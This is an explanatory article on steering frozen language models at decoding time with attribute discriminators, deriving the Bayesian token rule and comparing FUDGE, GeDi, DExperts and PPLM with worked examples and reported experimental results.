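# Steering a frozen language model with attribute discriminators during decoding

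## How a discriminator changes the next-token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Decoding turns these probabilities into text by choosing one token, adding it to the text, and repeating the process with the model's new probabilities. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always chooses the most probable token. Other methods choose at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is chosen about three times in ten.

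Large language models learn from web text and reproduce its habits, including abusive and gloomy ones. Users often want something narrower, such as a friendly reply, a paragraph about space travel or a translation in formal English. A property that the text should have is called an attribute, and producing text that has it is called controllable text generation. In an example from *A Survey of Controllable Text Generation using Transformer-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2022), a system given the opening words "I am always" and the attribute "positive sentiment" should write something like "I am always happy to see you".

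One way to give text a desired attribute is to intervene while a frozen language model writes. Frozen means that the model's parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, do not change. A separate model, the discriminator, estimates how likely a complete or partial text is to have the attribute. The decoder combines those estimates with the probabilities from the language model (the generator) and picks the next token from the result. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, calls this approach classifier-guided decoding. In the survey, the classifier may be an ordinary pre-trained model, an outside service, or a reward model, which scores text numerically for quality or preference.

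Zhang and colleagues doubted that using a discriminator to steer a frozen language model could give fine-grained control. They argued that the discriminator and the generator are mismatched, which harms both control and text quality. Whether they were right depends on what the discriminator has to estimate, which can be derived mathematically.

### Why anyone steers a frozen model

The best-known alternative is fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters by training it further on examples that have the attribute. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, object that each new attribute then needs its own data and training, and that the altered model may lose fluency or variety. Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, point out that the fine-tuning examples differ from the model's usual text in many ways besides the attribute, and that the model picks up those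 differences too. For example, a model fine-tuned on legal letters to make its writing formal may well also start writing about law.

Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged and states the request at the start of the input. It needs no discriminator or training, but its success depends on how well the model follows the instruction. *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) cites earlier tests in which prompted models struggled with exact, fine-grained constraints.

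*PromptCD* (2026) sorts methods for steering without retraining into three groups, depending on whether they act on the prompt, the model's internal activations, or the token probabilities. Most discriminator methods belong to the last group, but the categories are not strict. Lorandi and Belz classify several of these methods as hybrids because their developers first fine-tune a small external model, then use it to adjust the output of a large frozen one.

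Yang and Klein's method is practical because it needs only the generator's output probabilities. They can later swap in a larger generator if it divides text into the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues expected this advantage to grow as models became too big to retrain cheaply. Their summary table lists slower generation as the drawback, since the extra computation happens every time the model is used instead of during training.

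### Bayes' rule for the next token

In rejection sampling, the generator writes complete texts unaided, and we discard every one that lacks the attribute. The remaining texts are examples of what the generator writes when its text happens to have the attribute. They are the natural target for steering because they have the attribute and are otherwise the generator's own work. Yang and Klein describe this procedure as simple in principle but very wasteful in practice. If one text in ten thousand has the attribute, the generator must write ten thousand on average to get one.

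Bayes' rule offers a way to reach the same target one token at a time. Write x₁…xᵢ₋₁ for the prefix, the part of the text written so far, xᵢ for a candidate next token and *a* for the attribute. Consider the chance that xᵢ comes next and that the finished text has *a*. There are two ways to compute it, depending on which of the two events comes first in the calculation, and both must give the same number:

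P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ) = P(a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a)

The last term is the one the decoder needs: the probability of the token, given that the finished text will have the attribute. Dividing by the term next to it gives

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) = P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ) / P(a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) contains the rule in this full form and treats the fraction as a control signal. It compares the chance of success after the candidate with the chance of success before it. A token that improves the prospects has a fraction above 1 and gains probability, and a token that spoils them loses it. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the decoder can leave it out, multiply the two remaining terms and rescale the products to add up to 1. The usual statement of the rule is therefore

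P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, a) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The generator supplies one factor and the discriminator supplies the other.

Nothing in the derivation is approximate, but it holds only for one reading of P(a | x₁…xᵢ). That term has to be the chance that the finished text, *as this generator would complete it*, has the attribute. Weng and colleagues write it out as a sum over every possible continuation:

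P(a | x₁…xᵢ) = Σ P(a | whole text) × P(continuation | x₁…xᵢ)

What Weng and colleagues call the expected attribute probability is an average over all possible continuations, each weighted by the probability that the generator would write it. No one can compute this average directly for an ordinary language model. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, the sum has about 10⁸⁶ terms, so every practical discriminator approximates the average instead.

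Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, derive the same rule from a checker that passes or fails a complete text. Among all distributions over texts that produce only passing texts, they find the one closest to the generator's own, as measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The solution multiplies each token's probability by the generator's success rate after that token, meaning the chance that its finished text will pass, and divides by the success rate before it. They also prove that this token-by-token solution is unique, so a discriminator steers towards a different distribution unless its estimates are proportional to the true success rates across the candidate tokens.

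The discriminator in Bayes' rule has to predict the label of the finished text from the part generated so far, whereas a standard sentiment classifier labels a complete review. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), a paper on keeping a chatbot's replies easy enough for learners, warns that off-the-shelf classifiers will not work for this reason. Yang and Klein train their classifier for this task on prefixes, each with the label of the whole text it came from.

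The correct forecast also depends on which generator completes the text. After "The service was quick", a generator that often produces complaints may continue with the cold soup, while another praises the dessert. The correct value of P(a | x₁…xᵢ) therefore differs between the two generators, even though the prefix is the same.

### A worked example

Suppose the prefix is "The meal was" and the desired attribute is positive sentiment. For simplicity, the generator has only three candidates for the next token: "fine" with probability 0.6, "awful" with 0.3 and "superb" with 0.1. The discriminator estimates the probability that the finished text will be positive as 0.5 after "fine", 0.05 after "awful" and 0.95 after "superb".

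Multiplying the pairs gives 0.300, 0.015 and 0.095. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.41, gives steered probabilities of about 0.73 for "fine", 0.04 for "awful" and 0.23 for "superb".

"Awful" has almost vanished and "superb" has more than doubled. "Fine" has also gained, although the discriminator gives it only a 0.5 chance of leading to positive text, because 0.5 is above the sum of 0.41. That sum is the average of the discriminator's three estimates, weighted by how often the generator picks each token. If the estimates are correct, it is the chance that the text would have turned out positive without steering. It is also the denominator in the full form of the rule, P(a | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), so "fine" gains by a factor of 0.5/0.41, or about 1.2. Meng and colleagues use this averaging property to check their own discriminator during training. Its value for a prefix should equal the weighted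 average of its values one token later, and they penalise it where it does not.

The example also shows how errors can arise. Suppose this generator would continue "The meal was fine" into a positive text 80 times in 100, but the discriminator's 0.5 comes from other people's reviews, where "fine" is fainter praise. The correct steered probabilities would then be about 0.81, 0.03 and 0.16. The discriminator's error shifts probability away from "fine", mostly to "superb". The output is still positive, but more enthusiastic than the positive texts this generator would write by itself.

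### Control strength

Few systems use the rule in its pure form. Most raise the discriminator's factor to a power, the control strength, for which many authors write λ:

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × P(a | x₁…xᵢ)^λ

At λ = 0 the discriminator's factor equals 1 for every token, so the probabilities are those of the unsteered generator, as *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022) notes. At λ = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) sets λ above 1 to steer more strongly towards the desired class. In the meal example, the steered probabilities change as follows.

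| Next token | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| awful | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| superb | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.99 |

At λ = 1, the discriminator mainly removes the bad option, "awful". Since "awful" then has almost no probability left, raising λ further mostly shifts probability from "fine" to the more emphatic "superb". "Superb" overtakes "fine" at about λ = 2.8. Under greedy decoding, which Krause and colleagues use, the text would switch abruptly from one word to the other at that point.

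Raising the discriminator's estimate to the power of 3 gives the same result as asking for three attributes with identical estimates and treating them as independent, so the decoder counts one piece of evidence three times. Yang and Klein note that the strength is trivial to adjust in their system but that doing so departs from the Bayesian factorization, and they chose not to adjust it in their poetry experiment. In the example here, 23 per cent of the positive texts the generator would write after "The meal was" continue with "superb", but at strength 3 the share is 53 per cent. Improving the discriminator would not bring the share back down, because the example already assumes that its estimates are correct.

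Developers accept this because a real discriminator is often underconfident or wrong, and a higher power gets the attribute into the text more reliably. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025) write in *ECO Decoding* that a fixed strength can reduce fluency because it keeps pushing toward the attribute even when the sentence already has it or grammar calls for one particular word.

### The argument that the two models do not match

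Zhang and colleagues make their case in one short paragraph of their survey's chapter on open challenges. They grant that control during decoding is cheap in training and preserves most of the original model's character. Their complaint is that existing methods are rudimentary in most cases and rely on an external discriminator. Laid out step by step, the argument runs:

1. Developers train the discriminator apart from the generator.
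2. There is therefore "a distribution gap between the discriminator and the generator".
3. Guidance is therefore coarser.
4. The quality of the text therefore falls.
5. Fine-grained tasks are therefore hard to reach, in particular the control of several attributes at once and data-to-text generation, which means writing prose that states the facts in a structured record, all of them and no others.

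In the January 2022 version of the paragraph, Zhang and colleagues also blamed a lack of information exchange between the two models. By August 2023 they had dropped that point and added the sentence about data-to-text and multi-attribute control, which makes the broadest claim. They connected it to the rest with "in addition", so they may have meant it as a separate observation. The claim is stronger as the last step of the argument, because the earlier steps would then explain why the difficulty exists and what might remove it.

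The survey includes no experiment that tests these claims, and the paragraph that makes them cites none. The closest support is elsewhere in the survey, which reports that PPLM, an early method by Dathathri and colleagues that steers with a small classifier, is slightly weak in fluency as measured by perplexity. Perplexity is a score of how poorly a language model predicts a text. The survey's summary table also lists lower text quality as a trait of decoding-time methods in general. Neither entry identifies a distribution gap as the cause. The same table lists better controllability than fine-tuning for these methods, which is hard to reconcile with coarse guidance unless "coarse" means strong but imprecise.

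Training a discriminator separately from the generator does not by itself create a distribution gap, meaning a difference between the text the discriminator learned from and the text the generator writes. For their poetry experiment, Yang and Klein trained their discriminators separately, but on 10 million passages written by the generator itself.

Bayes' rule requires a new estimate for every candidate token at every step, but a discriminator usually learns from labels on whole texts. Its training signal may therefore be coarser than the token-level distinctions it has to make. This granularity gap is largely separate from the distribution gap, since it would remain even if every training text came from the generator.

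Quality can fall even without a mismatch between the discriminator and the generator. If the discriminator's estimates are exactly right and the strength is 1, steering the meal sentence still moves probability towards "superb", which had a low probability under the generator. Perplexity for that one token, measured by the generator's own probabilities, rises from about 2.5 to 2.6. The increase is small, but it means that a worse fluency score for steered text doesn't prove that the discriminator and the generator disagree.

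Zhang and colleagues suggest training the guiding model and the generator together, which they expect to give finer control and better text. This should help if the problems come from the separation between the two models. But the generator would no longer be frozen, so training would take more compute, and the method would lose the separation that they call, elsewhere in the survey, the main advantage of guiding a model from outside.

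## Discriminators that score each candidate token

To apply Bayes' rule, the decoder needs a separate discriminator estimate for every candidate next token. The generator computes its factor, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, in one pass over the prefix. An ordinary classifier returns only one number per text, so the decoder has to run it three times to compare "fine", "awful" and "superb" after "The meal was".

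A classifier that scores candidate tokens one at a time must run once for each candidate. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so scoring them all takes about 50,000 runs for each token written, or a million for a 20-token sentence. Developers have reduced the computation by scoring fewer candidates, using smaller classifiers, or replacing the classifier with a model that scores the whole vocabulary at once.

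### Running a classifier on every candidate

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, wanted to stop recurrent neural networks, then the standard kind of language model, from writing repetitive, generic and self-contradictory text. Their method, which later authors call weighted decoding, adds the scores of several discriminators to the generator's log-probability:

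score(text) = log P(text) + λ₁s₁(text) + λ₂s₂(text) + …

Each s is one discriminator's score and each λ is its weight. If the scores are log-probabilities, adding them multiplies the probabilities, so this is the Bayesian product with a separate control strength for each discriminator. Holtzman and colleagues learn the weights by comparing the scores of human continuations with those of the system's continuations.

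They used four discriminators. The first is meant to detect unnatural repetition and the second poor word choice, and both learned to distinguish human continuations from the generator's. The third, for relevance, learned to distinguish a passage's true continuation from a random one. The fourth predicts whether a new sentence contradicts or merely repeats an earlier one, and it learned from about 940,000 labelled sentence pairs in existing datasets. They trained the first three on prefixes because the decoder would apply them to unfinished text.

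The decoder keeps ten partial texts. At each step, the generator proposes the ten most likely next words for each text, the discriminators score all 100 results, and the decoder draws ten to keep, favouring high scores. Holtzman and colleagues also tried a method that needed less computation, in which the generator finished its ten best texts and the discriminators scored only those, but the ten were too similar to offer much choice. Scoring more candidates therefore produced better text, but Krause and colleagues point out that the computation grows in proportion to the number of candidates.

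In the evaluation, the system received five sentences from a novel or a hotel review and generated the next five. On 100 examples from the novels, human judges preferred its text in 47 per cent of votes and the unaided generator's in 32 per cent. For hotel reviews, the figures were 47 and 34 per cent. Judges also preferred the system's text to the novelists' own, by 53 to 29 per cent, though Holtzman and colleagues suspected that crowd workers read too quickly to follow the novelists' references to earlier events. Judges preferred the real hotel reviews to the system's text by 57 to 25 per cent.

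When the team tried the discriminators one at a time on hotel reviews, only the repetition discriminator improved overall quality, winning by 50 to 27. The contradiction discriminator made no difference (39 to 41). Holtzman and colleagues suggested two reasons: it had been trained on a different kind of text, and its score changed only when a sentence ended, so it couldn't help choose words within a sentence. These are the distribution gap and the granularity gap that Zhang and colleagues criticized four years later. But neither gap can fully explain the results, because the word-choice discriminator was trained on prefixes of the generator's own output and didn't improve overall quality either (38 to 38).

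### Predicting how the text will turn out

Yang and Klein's FUDGE, short for Future Discriminators for Generation, follows Bayes' rule more closely. Because its classifier trains on every prefix, a ten-token sentence labelled "formal" yields ten training examples, from the first token alone up to the full sentence, all with that label. To write one token, FUDGE goes through four steps:

1. The generator reads the prefix and returns a probability for every token.
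2. FUDGE keeps the 200 likeliest tokens and drops the rest.
3. The classifier reads the prefix with each of the 200 attached, and estimates the chance that the finished text will have the attribute.
4. FUDGE multiplies the two sets of probabilities, as in the meal example, and picks a token.

Scoring only the 200 likeliest tokens reduces the classifier's runs from 50,000 to 200, and each run is quick because the classifier is a small recurrent network. But a token outside the top 200 can never appear, however well it suits the attribute. Yang and Klein varied this limit in their topic experiment. Their measure of topic success was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so most of the benefit came from the likeliest tokens.

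Poetry was the most demanding of Yang and Klein's three tests. They gave GPT-2 the first line of the closing couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The model had to add a second line that was in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed), rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained one classifier for each requirement and added the classifiers' log-probabilities, which treats the requirements as independent.

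One successful line, written to rhyme with "fear", is "for this shall be the end. That's pretty clear." After "That's", the seventh syllable, "clear" would have rhymed immediately but left the line two syllables short. "Pretty" doesn't rhyme with "fear", but it makes a rhyme on the tenth syllable likely. A classifier that predicts how the line will end can score "pretty" higher for this reason, unlike one that evaluates only the line so far.

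FUDGE met all three requirements in 44 per cent of couplets, compared with 21 per cent for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned for the task. GPT-2 alone and PPLM, the earlier method that steers with a classifier's gradients, met them in none. Shakespeare's own lines passed 45 per cent of the time, mostly because the automatic checker rejects loose rhymes and old pronunciations. FUDGE reduced text quality. Its lines scored 0.44 on a grammar-scoring model, against 0.52 for GPT-2 alone, and perplexity rose from 44 to 71.

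Metre and rhyme are precise requirements, so success with them shows that a separately trained classifier can give more than coarse guidance. The conditions were favourable, however, because Yang and Klein had trained the classifiers on GPT-2's own output, which removes most of the mismatch between the training text and the text scored during decoding. Simple rules could also label millions of passages automatically, and few attributes are that easy to label.

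In the topic experiment, a list of words represented each of seven topics, such as space or politics. The classifier estimated the chance that a given word would appear later in the text, and FUDGE steered the text toward including four words from the list. Each method generated 420 texts of 80 tokens. Counting the listed words would reward repeating them, so Yang and Klein counted distinct words from a second, hidden list of closely related words.

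| Method | Hidden topic words per text | Grammar score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.22 | 0.81 | 37.1 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 24.9 |
| Fixed bonus for listed words | 0.14 | 0.59 | 33.8 |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 0.78 | 43.1 |
| FUDGE | 0.59 | 0.79 | 40.7 |

The "fixed bonus" method is a crude form of weighted decoding that raises the probability of every listed word at every step, without looking ahead. It often got stuck repeating the list. Its perplexity was still lower than GPT-2's alone, but human judges rated its fluency 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for FUDGE. In a direct comparison with PPLM, judges found 74 per cent of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45 per cent of PPLM's, with similar fluency. When Yang and Klein doubled the strength from four words to eight, the count of hidden words rose to 0.76, but perplexity rose to 56.5.

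The last test was to translate informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. This time the classifier learned from people's writing about entertainment and music, which resembles neither the conversations nor the translation model's output. FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 and BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 17.0 to 18.0. A two-stage system that translated first and then rewrote the result in a formal style scored 0.96 for formality, but its BLEU fell to 7.9 because it lost much of the meaning. Yang and Klein kept the strength at 1 and did not try a classifier trained on the translation model's own output, so the experiment can't establish whether the mismatch between the classifier's training text and that output kept FUDGE's gain small.

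### Scoring the whole vocabulary in two passes

Krause and colleagues avoided a separate run for each candidate by using a language model as the classifier. For GeDi, short for generative discriminator, they fine-tuned a medium-sized GPT-2 on labelled texts, each starting with its label. This produced a class-conditional language model, which predicts different next tokens after the label "positive" than after the label "negative".

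Such a model gives the probability of a text for each label, and Bayes' rule turns this into the probability of the label for a text. If half of the training texts have the attribute, then

P(a | x₁…xᵢ) = P(x₁…xᵢ | a) / [P(x₁…xᵢ | a) + P(x₁…xᵢ | not a)]

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The decoder already has the product for the prefix from earlier steps, so it needs only the probability of the newest token. Running the model once with the label "positive" and once with "negative" gives this probability under each label for every token in the vocabulary, so scoring all the candidates takes two runs instead of 50,000.

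Suppose the prefix "The meal was" is equally likely under both labels. If "superb" has probability 0.09 after the positive label and 0.01 after the negative one, its score is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. Now suppose the model was trained on film reviews and gives "cinematic" an inflated probability of 0.2 under both labels. Its score is 0.5, the same as for any neutral word, so the bias towards film vocabulary cancels out.

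In principle, this score is the forecast that Bayes' rule requires, because the probability a class-conditional model assigns to a prefix sums over every possible continuation. But the model weights those continuations by how likely they are in film reviews, whereas the rule requires weighting them by how likely the generator is to produce them.

Krause and colleagues found that the plain formula stopped working in long texts, where every candidate received a score close to 0 or close to 1. Suppose, for example, that each of the first 50 tokens was 1.2 times as likely under the positive label. Together they favour "positive" by about 9,100 to 1. A gloomy next word that is nine times as likely under the negative label would lower the odds to about 1,000 to 1, a score of 0.999. A cheerful word that is nine times as likely under the positive label would instead raise them to about 82,000 to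 1, a score of 0.99999. These scores are too close together to affect the choice.

GeDi therefore takes the nth root of each text probability, where n is the length of the text, here 51. The scores in the example become about 0.53 for the gloomy word and 0.56 for the cheerful one. The gap is still narrow, which helps to explain why GeDi uses control strengths of 30 for sentiment and 150 for topics, while FUDGE uses the equivalent of 1 for its couplets and translations. A strength of 30 raises the cheerful word's probability relative to the gloomy one's by a factor of about 3.2. The adjusted score is a useful signal, but it is no longer the probability that the text has the attribute, so GeDi no longer follows the exact Bayesian rule.

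GeDi also filters the vocabulary. It ranks tokens by their discriminator score and keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose steered probabilities add up to at least a set threshold. In the earlier meal example, the steered probabilities at strength 1 were 0.73 for "fine", 0.04 for "awful" and 0.23 for "superb", and the discriminator ranked "superb" first. With a threshold of 0.3, which Krause and colleagues used for sentiment, the filter keeps "superb" and "fine" and removes "awful". With the threshold of 0.2 that they used for toxicity and topics, it keeps only "superb". The filter can therefore remove the generator's most probable token.

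The team tested the filter and the weighting together and separately, at similar perplexity. An outside classifier found the desired sentiment in 96 per cent of texts with both, 95 per cent with the filter alone and 86 per cent with the weighting alone. For toxicity, the weighting mattered more than the filter. With both, 8 per cent of texts were toxic, against 13 per cent with the weighting alone and 24 per cent with the filter alone.

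Krause and colleagues tested whether a discriminator trained in one domain could steer text in another. They trained GeDi on film reviews and used it to guide a larger GPT-2 as it continued the openings of book chapters. Readers rated the positivity of the results from 1 to 5. The unsteered model averaged 3.16. GeDi raised the average to 3.73 when steering toward positive text and lowered it to 2.15 when steering toward negative text. PPLM reached 3.70 and 2.57 but took more than 30 times as long.

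Readers thought that 61 per cent of continuations resembled film reviews when the class-conditional model wrote them by itself, but fewer than 5 per cent did when it only guided the larger GPT-2. A discriminator trained on quite different text can therefore steer a model without making the output resemble that text, at least for an attribute as broad as sentiment. However, steering towards negative text lowered the fluency rating from 4.35 to 4.06.

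GeDi also reduced toxicity. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke offensive continuations, readers judged 60 per cent of the larger GPT-2's texts toxic without steering and 27 per cent with GeDi. For GPT-3, a model about 500 times the size of the discriminator, the toxic share fell from 57 to 21 per cent, with little change in fluency. OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 most likely tokens, so GeDi had to choose among those, and Krause and colleagues tripled the control strength to compensate.

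The method also extends to topics absent from its training data. The discriminator learned to judge whether a topic word matched a text, so it could then be given a new word. After training on three kinds of news without sport, it raised the share of texts about sport from 6 to 62 per cent. When world news was left out instead, the share of texts about world news rose only from 22 to 30 per cent.

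A small classifier can also reduce the computation needed for scoring, but the one Krause and colleagues tested did worse than GeDi. It was a recurrent network that scored every token in the vocabulary, and it produced the desired sentiment in 73 per cent of texts, with higher perplexity than GeDi. This does not refute FUDGE, which relies on similar networks, because Krause and colleagues chose the network's settings for accuracy on held-out text and mention no training on prefixes, which FUDGE depends on.

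### Comparing two language models directly

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, kept the pair of contrasting language models but left out the step that turns their predictions into a class probability. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on text with the desired attribute and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite one. All three models read the same prefix and give each token a logit, the raw score that a model later converts into a probability. The method adds the difference between the experts' logits to the generator's:

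steered logit = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the generator, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α is the control strength. Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so the steered probability is proportional to

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) × [P⁺(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) / P⁻(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)]^α

Dividing GeDi's formula for "a" by its formula for "not a" gives the odds that the text has the attribute, and each new token multiplies those odds by the same kind of ratio as the one in brackets. DExperts is therefore a discriminator only in the loose sense that it uses the evidence a discriminator would use. It never estimates whether the text has the attribute.

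The difference affects how strongly each method steers. In the "superb" example, where the word has probability 0.09 under the positive label and 0.01 under the negative one, GeDi's basic formula gives a score of 0.9. At strength 1, this raises the word's probability relative to a neutral word's by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. With DExperts the factor is 9, or 81 at the strength of 2 used against toxicity. A class probability also levels off near 1 once a text is clearly positive, so GeDi's basic formula stops steering. The DExperts ratio has no such limit, so DExperts steers just as strongly when the text is already very positive.

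To limit the damage, Liu and colleagues first cut the vocabulary to the generator's most likely tokens, which together hold 90 per cent of the probability, and then add the difference between the experts' scores. A token outside this set cannot be chosen, however large its ratio. Here the cut helps fluency but saves hardly any computation, because each expert still scores the whole vocabulary in one pass.

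In the main experiment, experts trained on public comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless steered a large GPT-2 on 10,000 harmless prompts. The system generated 25 continuations for each prompt, and an automatic toxicity detector checked them.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
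| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Small experts removed as much toxicity as large ones, though with somewhat higher perplexity. About 650 toxic comments were enough training data for DExperts to match GeDi. Human judges, who saw only one pair of continuations at a time, found a smaller effect than the toxicity detector did. They rated DExperts less toxic than plain GPT-2 only 10 percentage points more often than they rated it more toxic, and they found the two equally fluent.

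For sentiment, the hardest prompts were those that GPT-2 had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. On average, 36 per cent of DExperts' continuations of these prompts were positive, compared with 27 per cent of GeDi's. The positive expert alone reached 44 per cent, but its perplexity was much higher and its text tended to turn to films whatever the subject, as did the text that GeDi's model generated by itself. An anti-expert without an expert reached only 4 per cent, so steering away from negative text evidently does not reliably produce positive text.

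From these results Liu and colleagues conclude that combining language models' probabilities directly works better than using them to estimate a class. The comparison does not isolate that choice, because GeDi also had a different training set, its own filter and a different control strength. It also ran with a repetition penalty of 1.2. Krause and colleagues had used that value for greedy decoding, but 1.05 for random sampling, the method Liu and colleagues used. A heavier penalty pushes the text towards less probable words, so it may account for part of GeDi's high perplexity.

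*Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) combines classifier scores and language-model predictions in one formula. In its toxicity tests on the smallest generator, FUDGE did better than steering with specially prompted copies of the generator, and combining the two did much better than either alone.

### Classifier-guided decoding in 2026

Surveys classify these methods differently. *Why is constrained neural language generation particularly challenging?* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2022) lists DExperts under fine-tuning, separately from discriminative approaches. The August 2026 survey *Beyond Tokens* puts it under contrastive decoding, which subtracts one set of predictions from another. The survey's general formula for contrastive decoding is the version of DExperts that has only an anti-expert and uses the generator as the expert. *Beyond Tokens* also puts FUDGE under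 "heuristic-guided" decoding, next to search methods, although FUDGE only multiplies the generator's token probabilities by a classifier's. The survey's "classifier-guided" category therefore leaves out some methods that steer with a classifier.

The same survey shows a shift in how classifiers are used. In its table of guided methods, the latest entries that steer toxicity or sentiment with a trained scorer, including one that uses a reward model, date from 2023. Most later entries address other problems. One uses a verifier to check each step of a chain of reasoning, another uses a program-analysis tool to guide code generation, and a third scores image descriptions by how well they match the image. Outside the table, the survey describes Jailbreak Value Decoding, which makes the same kind of prediction as FUDGE with harm as the attribute, estimating at any point in a reply the probability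 that harmful content will follow.

Contrastive methods have multiplied over the same period, and many of them need no labelled data. Some compare a model's predictions with and without a document, and others compare the predictions of its early and late layers. Their weakness is that someone has to choose a suitable contrast, and *Beyond Tokens* reports that the best choice varies between datasets.

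The computation needed to score candidates remains a problem for guided decoding. Some newer systems explore a tree of possible continuations and use a learned model to estimate the value of each branch. According to *Beyond Tokens*, these systems scale poorly to larger problems because each added branch needs its own evaluation.

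## Steering with gradients and with scores of the whole text

FUDGE, GeDi and DExperts adjust the next-token probabilities after the generator computes them. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which changes the generator's internal activations before it computes those probabilities. Later methods score complete texts instead of candidate tokens, so they can use an ordinary classifier trained only on finished text.

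### One step of PPLM

PPLM's classifier takes as input the generator's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model, averaged over the tokens so far. Because GPT-2's hidden states already encode much of the text's meaning, the classifier needs only one layer, with about a thousand parameters per attribute. For topics, a word list can replace the classifier, and the score is then the log of the total probability that the generator gives to the listed words.

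GPT-2 stores activations called keys and values for every token it has read, and uses them to predict the next one. PPLM changes these stored activations, H, by an amount ΔH that starts at zero. Each new token takes five steps:

1. The generator runs forward over the prefix and produces hidden states and next-token probabilities.
2. The classifier estimates log P(a | x), the log-probability of the attribute. The next token does not exist yet, so PPLM stands in a blend of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.
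3. A backward pass computes the gradient *g*, which shows how a small change in each stored activation would affect log P(a | x).
4. PPLM moves ΔH a small distance in the direction that raises log P(a | x). It usually repeats this update three to ten times.
5. The generator runs forward again with H + ΔH, and PPLM draws a token from the new probabilities.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ

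where α is the step size and γ controls how far the update evens out large and small gradients. The change passes through the generator's own computation, so it can also favour words that no one listed. In one text steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" appeared before the first word from the list, "laws".

Dathathri and colleagues found that these updates, left unchecked, soon produce unrealistic text that merely fools the classifier. They added two safeguards. The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the changed and unchanged next-token distributions, which enters the gradient with a weight of 0.01. The second mixes the two distributions when PPLM draws the token:

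final probability ∝ (changed probability)^m × (original probability)^(1−m)

with m between 0.8 and 0.95. Suppose m is 0.9 and the updates have raised a token from one in a million to 0.2. The mixture gives it 0.06 before rescaling, whereas a token with probability 0.2 in both distributions keeps its 0.2.

The classifier was trained on labels for whole sentences, but PPLM optimizes only the next token, which Dathathri and colleagues call greedy. They warn that choosing whichever token the classifier scores highest would make the text less varied and could make it degenerate, so they shift the whole distribution and sample from it.

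### What PPLM's tests found

The team compared single texts with texts chosen from several candidates. To choose, they discarded repetitive candidates and kept the one with the best classifier score. Human judges assessed topic and sentiment, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

| Method | On topic | Fluency, topic texts | Perplexity, topic texts | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment texts | Perplexity, sentiment texts |
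|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one text | 11.1% | 3.60 | 39.9 | 19.3% | 3.54 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 3.68 | 38.4 | 41.5% | 3.65 | 44.6 |
| PPLM, one text | 46.9% | 3.39 | 43.6 | 39.6% | 2.79 | 41.8 |
| PPLM, best of several | 51.7% | 3.52 | 44.0 | 73.7% | 3.29 | 46.6 |

For topics, most of the gain came from the gradient. For sentiment, choosing among unsteered texts succeeded as often as steering a single text, and the results read much better. When scored by an outside sentiment classifier, the four methods ranked similarly but differed less, with success rates from 52 per cent for GPT-2 alone to 79 per cent for PPLM with selection.

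Steering a single text towards a sentiment lowered the judges' fluency ratings by 0.75 points, but perplexity also fell slightly, so perplexity alone would not have revealed the loss of fluency.

PPLM also beat a simple form of weighted decoding at controlling topic, by 48 per cent to 36. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting activations works better than reweighting the output. But FUDGE, which also reweights the output, later beat PPLM, which suggests that the problem was the simple weighting they tested rather than reweighting in general.

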